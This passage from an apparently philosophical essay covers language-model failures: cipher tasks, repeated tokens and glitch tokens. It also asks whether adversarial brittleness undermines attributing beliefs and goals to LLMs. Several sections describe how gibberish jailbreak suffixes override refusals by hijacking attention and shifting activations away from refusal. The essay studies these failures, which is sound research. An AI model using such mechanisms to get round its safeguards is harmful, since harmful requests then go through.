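Goh and colleagues compare this with the Stroop effect, in which people are slower and make more mistakes when naming the colour of the ink if, for example, the word "green" is printed in red. CLIP made many mistakes on such words and, unlike people, couldn't slow down to get them right.

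### Which tasks a next-word predictor finds hard

An explanation can also start from what training rewards, without looking inside the network. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) call this use of the design stance the teleological approach. Language models spend most of their training predicting the next word of text from the internet, so the researchers predicted that these models would do worse on rare tasks than on equally simple common ones. They also expected worse performance when the correct answer was an improbable piece of text, even if the task had only one correct answer.

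The argument for the second prediction uses Bayes' rule. When a model decodes a message, the best candidate is the one with the highest value of

(probability of the coded message, given this answer) × (probability of this answer as a piece of text)

For a perfect decoder, the first factor is zero for every wrong answer, so the second makes no difference. But a trained network's estimates are never perfect. Suppose the first factor is 0.9 for the correct answer and 0.05 for a wrong one, but the wrong answer is 30 times as probable as the correct one when each is considered simply as text. The wrong answer then scores 1.5 and the correct one 0.9. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a model's behaviour should look as if it performed this calculation, not that it actually does.

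They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on simple ciphers that shift each letter a fixed number of places in the alphabet. The commonest shifts in a large sample of internet text were 1, 3 and 13. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages with each of these shifts, but less than 3% with any of the other 22. Other pairs of tasks gave similar results:

| Common task | GPT-4's accuracy | Rare task | GPT-4's accuracy |
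|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift of 3 | 76% | Decode a shift of 2 | 2% |
| Join the first letters of words | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |
| Sort words alphabetically | 80% | Sort them in reverse | 32% |

In all seven pairs of tasks the researchers tried, models did better on the more common one. The explanation predicts similar accuracy when two tasks are about equally common, and GPT-4 got 82% right when sorting numbers in ascending order and 80% in descending order. This is evidence against blaming the trouble with reversed words on a general weakness at sorting backwards.

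The prediction about improbable answers also held. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages encoded with a shift of 13 when the answer was an ordinary sentence, but only 13% when it was a jumble of words. In one error, it changed "Copyright Users" to "Prophetic Users".

One result didn't fit the prediction: GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with 13, although 13 was by far the most common in the sample. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text may have contained a different mixture of documents. This could be true, but it still needs to be checked.

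In this case, explaining the behaviour by beliefs gives a clear but wrong prediction. Anyone who can shift letters by one place and by three can presumably shift them by two. If a pupil could shift them by one and three but not by two, we would doubt that she had understood the method.

The 2023 results don't show how much the researchers had already noticed about GPT-4 before they made their predictions. OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, gives a better test because the predictions were already in print. It had extra training in step-by-step reasoning, but McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, found that its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. In all four types of task they used for this test, o1 also tended to generate more text when reasoning towards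 an improbable answer.

The prediction about rare tasks did less well. On the original tests, o1 scored about the same on both tasks in each pair, including 100% for first letters and 99.9% for second letters. The researchers suspected that these tests had become too easy, so they made two of them harder. When all the words to be sorted began with "i", o1 did substantially better at alphabetical order than at reverse order. It also decoded shifts of 13 better than shifts of 12, unless the answers were highly probable. These results support the prediction, but they come from tests that the researchers devised after the original ones had shown little difference.

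The teleological approach can also fit more results as training becomes more varied. McCoy and colleagues attribute o1's improvement to its training in reasoning and its remaining weaknesses to next-word prediction. Both explanations are plausible, but together they could account for almost any score. A forecast for a newer model would have to specify beforehand which differences should remain.

o1-preview is now two years old, and reasoning models have become much stronger, so its scores are a poor guide to which ciphers current models can decode. The prediction is only that some tasks are harder for a model than others. Researchers could therefore test it on the newest models by using more difficult versions of these tasks, or by measuring how much text the models generate before answering.

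### When a model stops repeating a word

In the last case, the failure was observed before it was explained. A language model asked to repeat an ordinary word over and over sometimes drifts into unrelated text. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traces this to how models treat the first token of a text.

Models tend to give the first token a great deal of attention weight, whatever it is. This habit, called an attention sink, helps them to write fluently, but it requires the network to recognise which token came first. The first token has nothing earlier to attend to, so an attention head gives it only its own contribution, v. Now suppose that every token so far is the same word. A later copy receives

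A₁v + A₂v + … + Aₙv = v

because the attention weights A₁ to Aₙ add up to 1. To an early layer, this copy looks just like a first token. In practice, other words come before the repetition, so the resemblance becomes close only after many copies. The network then treats ordinary tokens in the middle of the text as if they were the first.

If this explanation is right, repetition is only one way to cause the failure. Yona and colleagues found that some sequences without repetition disrupted the same mechanism. They also designed a small change to the model that fixed the problem without harming its general performance. Both results deserve the highest grade. Someone who thought the model might be getting bored, as a person would, would have no reason to expect the same failure from a sequence without repetition.

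But researchers looked for this mechanism only because they knew about the failure. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that the search for a mechanism typically begins with a phenomenon that needs explaining, and say that a good mechanistic explanation makes clear how one could change that phenomenon. An explanation can therefore reasonably start from a known failure, as long as researchers go on to test something new.

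### Grading the explanations of images, suffixes and glitch tokens

The same grades apply to the explanations of the three main kinds of failure. Researchers already knew about every failure in this table.

| Explanation | What it predicted | Test and outcome | Grade | What beliefs and goals predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny changes add up (Goodfellow and colleagues, 2014) | Small changes in the harmful direction should fool even the simplest classifier | They fooled it on 99.9% of digits | New effect | It will name any digit that people can still read (wrong) |
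| Faint but useful patterns (Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) | Training on perturbed pictures with wrong labels should teach a network to label ordinary ones | It did, but not with Nakkiran's perturbations | New effect | A network taught to call deer "dogs" will do so (wrong, except with Nakkiran's perturbations) |
| Superposition (Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) | Giving every class its own dimension should remove adversarial examples | It did in small networks, but overlaps between classes predicted little in accurate image classifiers | New effect, in small networks only | Nothing specific |
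| Suffixes take over attention (Ben-Tov and colleagues, 2025) | Blocking the suffix's path to the markers should restore refusals | It almost always did in Gemma 2 | New effect | The model will refuse with or without the suffix (wrong) |
| Suffixes push activations away from refusal (Ball and colleagues, 2025) | A larger push should go with more successful attacks | It did in most models, though the match was much closer in some than in others | Fit | If a suffix works like an argument, it will work best on similar requests (barely true) |
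| Glitch tokens are under-trained (Land and Bartolo, 2024) | The weights should reveal which tokens will fail | Typically 5% to 50% of flagged tokens failed | Forecast | The model will repeat any word on request (wrong) |
| " petertodd" reveals a hidden character (2023) | Nothing definite beyond the outputs already collected | No controlled test | Story | This is itself an explanation by beliefs and goals |

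Some of these grades are debatable. Goodfellow and colleagues already knew that small changes could fool networks, so their result was new mainly because such a simple method worked on such a simple classifier. Ilyas and colleagues' result was more surprising, because hardly anyone would have expected it without their explanation. Ball and colleagues' measurements could earn a higher grade if someone used them to predict which new attacks would succeed before those attacks finished running.

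The last column understates how well beliefs and goals predict a chatbot's behaviour. Researchers noticed most of these inputs precisely because predictions based on beliefs and goals had failed on them. On new, ordinary requests, people who expect a chatbot to answer a question about cooking and refuse to help with a crime are usually right, and they make these predictions in advance without looking at the model's weights.

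Changing the beliefs we attribute to a model after each failure deserves less credit than predicting the failures in advance. Saying that GPT-3 dislikes certain words doesn't explain its failures, because it doesn't help us predict which other words it will fail to repeat.

### Predicting some failure and predicting this one

It is much easier to predict that a system will fail on some input than to say which one. Suppose a model fails on one token in 10,000, chosen at random, and has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The probability that at least one token fails is

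1 − 0.9999^50,257 ≈ 99.3%

Anyone who predicts, for whatever reason, that there will be a failure somewhere is therefore almost certain to be right, while someone who names one token at random has a 0.01% chance.

The under-training explanation does much better than a random guess. Land and Bartolo flagged tokens in GPT-J, and about a fifth of them failed. If their list included nearly all the failing tokens, a token picked at random from the whole vocabulary would fail only about once in 250 tries. But the explanation doesn't predict what the model will write when it fails. The predictions about the baseball and the word "meow" are more impressive because researchers predicted both the input that would cause the error and the wrong answer it would produce.

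McCoy and colleagues predicted which tasks and which kinds of answer would cause more errors, but not which particular sentences GPT-4 would get wrong. The explanations of suffixes are even less specific. Researchers have to run the model with a suffix in place to measure its effects, so they can't use these explanations to tell whether an unfamiliar string of gibberish will work just by reading it.

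Glitch tokens could have been an exception to the rule that failures are found before they are explained. Before 2023, developers already knew the facts about vocabularies and training behind the under-training explanation. Someone could have used those facts to predict that some tokens would cause trouble, then searched the weights for them. Instead, Rumbelow and Watkins found the tokens by accident, and the explanation came afterwards.

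## Whether brittleness counts against attributing beliefs and goals

Anyone who thought that ChatGPT understood requests and wanted to carry them out would have expected it to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp". The failure could be an exception to a good description, but a critic can argue that a system so easily thrown off course had no beliefs or goals to begin with:

1. A system believes or wants something only if it has stable dispositions to act accordingly.
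2. Language models lose such dispositions when somebody makes a meaningless change to the input, such as adding a suffix or a glitch token.
3. So language models have no beliefs or goals.

A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way in certain circumstances. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) treat belief as requiring both internal representations of the world and dispositions to act. They find the evidence on dispositions inconclusive. They quote the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who holds that to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. A woman who wants coffee and believes that the café on the corner is open will tend to walk there. She will cross the road if the pavement is closed, and go elsewhere if she sees that the café is shut. If she went to the post office instead just because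 she had changed her coat, we would doubt that she wanted coffee.

### How stable a disposition has to be

The first premise is plausible if "stable" allows for occasional failures. Interpretationists such as Dennett hold that a system has beliefs and goals if they explain its behaviour well enough. The explanation has to be accurate, cover many kinds of situation and be easy to use, but it may fail now and then. An interpretationist can therefore accept the first premise and still say that a chatbot's dispositions are stable enough despite a few failures on odd inputs.

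Representationalists, such as Fodor and Dretske, hold that a belief is an internal state that represents something and plays the right part in producing behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that stability matters on this view too, because if a representation doesn't reliably guide what a model does, it is doubtful whether it plays the part of a belief. So representationalists can't easily reject the first premise on the grounds that a state can exist without showing itself in behaviour.

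A disposition can also be blocked without being lost. A glass wrapped in padding survives a fall, but it is still fragile. A chatbot that complies with a harmful request when a gibberish suffix is added will still refuse the same request without the suffix. The critic can reply that someone who wanted to avoid harm would be disposed to resist the gibberish too. This is a reasonable standard, but it is stricter than stability under ordinary conditions.

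The conclusion that a model has no beliefs or goals is also much broader than the evidence. If a suffix stops a model from refusing harmful requests, that counts against the claim that the model wants to avoid harm, but it has little bearing on whether the model believes that Lima is the capital of Peru. To support the broader conclusion, the critic would have to find similar failures in nearly everything the model does.

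### What one failure is worth

In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) examine a more careful version of the argument, which they call the robustness strategy. They imagine a student who does well on her tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other teachers' tests. The tutor may begin to suspect that she has memorised his questions. By the same reasoning, a model with a certain capacity should succeed on every type of task for which that capacity is enough. If it fails on one, the capacity is no longer the best explanation of its successes, and we should be less confident that the model has it.

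How much less confident depends on how likely the failure would be if the model did have the capacity. Suppose we start at 50%, and a model without the capacity would fail a certain test 90% of the time. If a model with the capacity would fail it only 20% of the time, a failure lowers our confidence to

(0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 18%

If some feature of the test would make even a capable model fail 80% of the time, the same failure lowers our confidence only to 47%.

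Grzankowski and colleagues give a real example of such a feature. Language models have had trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry", which a model may receive as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry". They compare this to a limit of perception. Likewise, failing to repeat an unreadable glitch token is only weak evidence that a model doesn't understand the request.

Adversarial suffixes are stronger evidence against attributing goals than glitch tokens are, because they interfere with the same mechanism that ordinary refusals depend on. This makes the failure harder to blame on something separate from the supposed goal, such as the model's inability to read a token.

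Grzankowski and colleagues also compare some machine errors with human ones. In an old riddle, a car crash kills a father and injures his son, and the surgeon says, "I can't operate – that boy is my son!" The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Language models have given this answer even when the riddle was changed so that the mother had died in the crash. People make a similar mistake when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Many answer "two", without noticing that it was Noah. This is a good reason not to conclude from one hasty answer that a system can't reason. But the Moses question is not a close parallel to an adversarial suffix. In both the riddle and the Moses question, the answer stayed the same despite a change in meaning, whereas a suffix changes the answer without changing the request.

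Another difficulty is deciding what counts as a belief. If having a belief includes feeling uncomfortable when evidence contradicts it, as people often do, chatbots may have none, but on a very loose definition even a chess computer has beliefs. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that a catastrophic enough pattern of errors would be strong evidence against a capacity, but they don't say what pattern would qualify. Critics who set the standard only after seeing a model's failures can always choose one it doesn't meet.

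### Children and patronising aliens

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) reject the inference from bad performance to missing capacities, calling it the Performance–Existence Fallacy. Children give irrelevant answers, make things up and burst into tears because an imaginary friend told them to, yet nobody doubts that they have thoughts and plans. Cappelen and Dever also imagine aliens with perfect memories who conclude that humans have no minds because we can't remember everything that happened 742 days ago.

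Poor performance doesn't prove that a capacity is absent, but it is evidence of its absence. If a student fails the arithmetic tests set by every teacher except her tutor, the tutor has a reason to doubt that she can do arithmetic.

Their examples also differ from adversarial failures. The child's tears make sense once we know that the child believes an imaginary friend exists and has given an order. No such belief explains why GPT-3 answered "You're a jerk" when asked to repeat "StreamerBot". The aliens have found something that people can't do however the question is put, whereas a critic who argues from brittleness has found something that a model can do until somebody adds a meaningless string. The aliens would have a stronger case if people could recall what they did yesterday except when the question ended in a semicolon.

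### A new agent or a hidden goal

Goldstein and Levinstein think the case for internal representations is strong. One of their examples is a language model that researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a description of the board. The researchers then trained separate classifiers, called probes, to predict the board position from the model's activations. The probes classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%.

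The case that language models have dispositions to act is weaker. Models that write software can divide a task into steps, run tests and change their plans when something fails, behaviour that is easy to describe in terms of beliefs and goals. But small changes in a prompt's wording can greatly change what a model does. Goldstein and Levinstein call this instability potentially the most serious threat to the view that language models have beliefs and desires, and they suggest two replies.

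One reply is that each conversation creates a different agent. On this view, a chatbot that plays chess in one conversation and writes poetry in another is two agents, each with fairly stable goals. The reply works less well for adversarial suffixes. If a model that complied because of a suffix went on to help with other harmful requests in the same conversation, there would be some reason to posit a new agent with a new goal. But the new agent would have lasted for only one message if the model refused the next harmful request that came without a suffix. Glitch tokens are a bigger problem for the reply, because GPT-3 sometimes answered the same prompt differently on the next attempt, and each answer would have to come from a different agent.

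The other reply is that one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the different behaviour, and that a model sometimes says things it doesn't believe. But a user who makes a harmful request wants an answer with or without a suffix, so this goal doesn't explain why the model answers only when there is one. A user who asks for " SolidGoldMagikarp" isn't pleased to get "distribute" either. Both replies may explain ordinary sensitivity to wording, but not the effects of gibberish.

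### What looking inside can settle

Goldstein and Levinstein expect the question to be easier for representationalists, because researchers have complete access to a model's internal states. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) doubt that this access is enough. They discuss Herrmann and Levinstein's four conditions for calling an internal state a belief. Such states should generally be accurate, fit together, occur across different topics and guide what the model does.

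States other than belief can also meet these conditions. An electrician may treat every wire as live without believing that every wire is live. Philosophers call this acceptance. Acceptance guides action as belief does, but it depends on what is at stake, whereas belief depends on evidence. Telling them apart requires changing the stakes and the evidence separately and observing the effects. Friedman and Duede argue that current probes are too coarse for this.

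They raise the same problem for fragmented belief, which a person can use in some situations but not in others. A man may be unable to tell you his PIN but key it in correctly at a cash machine. If he knows his PIN, knowledge doesn't have to guide everything a person does, which is another reason to read the first premise loosely. If Zhao and colleagues are right that a model can still represent a request as harmful when a suffix makes it comply, the model may be in a similar position.

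Friedman and Duede think research on internal mechanisms can be useful, but that behaviour in varied conditions has to guide it. The work on suffixes fits this fairly well. Researchers found the problem by observing behaviour, but they couldn't have learned from behaviour alone that the effect passes through a few marker tokens.

Behaviour is hard to interpret too, because a change in what a model says may reflect a change in what it believes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) had this problem in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* when looking for clear examples of models lying. To call a statement a lie, one has to know that the speaker believes something else. A model that contradicts what it said in another conversation may be lying, or the new context may have changed its belief. Smith and colleagues think it is difficult to say what current models believe, and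 that the evidence may not determine a single answer.

This affects the second premise, because changing one's mind for a reason is not brittleness. Friedman and Duede describe an experiment in which researchers asked models for their views on questions such as whether to ban single-use plastics, and had them choose between single-use and reusable utensils. After the models had read about an issue or debated it, their stated views often changed, and their choices changed to match. Believers should respond to arguments, though perhaps not so readily. No one has shown that an adversarial suffix contains an argument, so a model's response to one remains a better example of brittleness than its response to most changes of context.

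Smith and colleagues also note that some models may consider a request carefully before refusing, while others have only learned to react to a surface sign of danger. They compare similar cases in animals. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may be trying to mislead its owner, or may just have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when the owner is plainly sceptical, habit is the better explanation. A chatbot could be tested by asking it how to "kill" a frozen computer program. If it refused this but helped with dangerous requests phrased mildly, its refusals would be a reaction to words. A suffix that stopped it refusing would then have disrupted a habit rather than a goal of avoiding harm.

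### Three conclusions and what they predict

One could conclude from this brittleness that language models have no beliefs or goals, that they have them within a range of ordinary inputs, or that they have them to some degree. These conclusions lead to different expectations.

| Conclusion | Glitch token | Adversarial suffix |
|---|---|---|
| No beliefs or goals, only reactions to surface patterns | Many ordinary words should cause similar trouble | Refusals should also fail under many ordinary rewordings |
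| Beliefs and goals within a range | The trouble should end when the same text arrives as well-trained tokens | Refusal should return without the suffix, and ordinary requests should stay as predictable as before |
| Beliefs and goals in degrees | The model may be able to do some things with the word and not others | The model may still judge the request harmful while complying |

The first row needs the words "only reactions to surface patterns", because simply denying that a model has beliefs and goals predicts nothing. Grzankowski and colleagues make this point about the claim that a model is just multiplying matrices or predicting the next word, which is true whether the model passes a test or fails it. The claim about surface patterns does make predictions, but they seem too pessimistic for glitch tokens, since models repeat most ordinary words without trouble. The evidence on refusals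 is more mixed. Zhao and colleagues studied persuasive rewordings that also got models to comply, but persuasion changes more than the surface wording of a request.

The second conclusion fits glitch tokens well, since Tang and colleagues repaired most of them in this way. The conclusion also fits the fact that models refuse again without the adversarial suffix.

In the third conclusion, "degrees" means that a state can be more or less of a belief, depending on how many of a belief's usual functions it performs and how well. This is different from confidence, since a person who is 70% sure that it will rain fully has that attitude. Goldstein and Levinstein allow that the conditions for representation come in degrees, and say that even robot vacuum cleaners may meet some of them a little. Grzankowski and colleagues instead propose a minimum standard. A system that meets it has a simple kind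 of belief, even if it lacks much that goes with belief in people.

Some results fit the third conclusion well. GPT-5 could give roughly the meaning of an Abkhaz word that it failed to repeat. An adversarial suffix may also preserve one function of the supposed belief while blocking another. A good test would be to ask a model whether a request is harmful while the suffix is still in place. If it answers yes and then complies, its action doesn't match its judgement, but if it answers no, the suffix has affected its judgement too.

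The weakness of the third conclusion is that almost any result fits some degree of belief. Calling a model "mostly" a believer doesn't help anyone predict which request it will mishandle. A defender would have to list a belief's functions beforehand and predict which ones will fail together. The second and third conclusions are compatible, since a model could have partial beliefs that work only on ordinary inputs.

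### Fixing the range in advance

One objection to the second conclusion is that it may be circular. If the range is defined as the set of inputs on which beliefs and goals predict a model's behaviour, they will predict it within that range by definition. The same method would let us attribute beliefs to a broken clock, provided we considered only the two moments a day when it shows the right time.

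We can describe the conditions in which beliefs and goals should explain a person's behaviour without mentioning what the person goes on to do. For example, we don't expect sensible answers from someone who is asleep or under anaesthetic, and we can usually tell that they are before we ask them anything. For a model, we need a similar rule for deciding which inputs such explanations should cover before anyone sees the response.

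Such a rule exists for glitch tokens, because Land and Bartolo's method flags suspicious tokens from the model's weights alone. In OLMo it missed only 8% of the tokens that failed. It also excludes many tokens that work, which makes the range smaller than necessary but doesn't make its definition circular.

For suffixes, one could exclude text that is very improbable as language, which a program can measure without looking at the model's reply. This rule would probably remove most gibberish, but it would also remove the garbled passage about Carly's starfish, even though models could often answer questions about such passages. A more serious problem is that the rule would let through readable text that makes models behave strangely, such as the spurious prompts about tone and ritual.

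Image classifiers are the hardest case. The altered panda looks like an ordinary photograph, so any rule based on what people see will include it. A rule could exclude pictures that somebody has altered to fool a network, but it would then depend on a picture's history, which the person using the network may not know.

Even a rule that avoids circularity may be wrong, so it needs testing. Friedman and Duede recommend severe tests, which a system would almost certainly fail if the hypothesis about it were false. They add that passing supports the hypothesis only for the kinds of situation tested. Researchers could write down the rule and the failure rate they expect, then collect new inputs that satisfy the rule. Some inputs should come from ordinary users and some from people trying to make the model fail. If only the second group finds many failures, the rule holds for ordinary use but not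 under attack, and researchers should add that limit to the rule before the next test.
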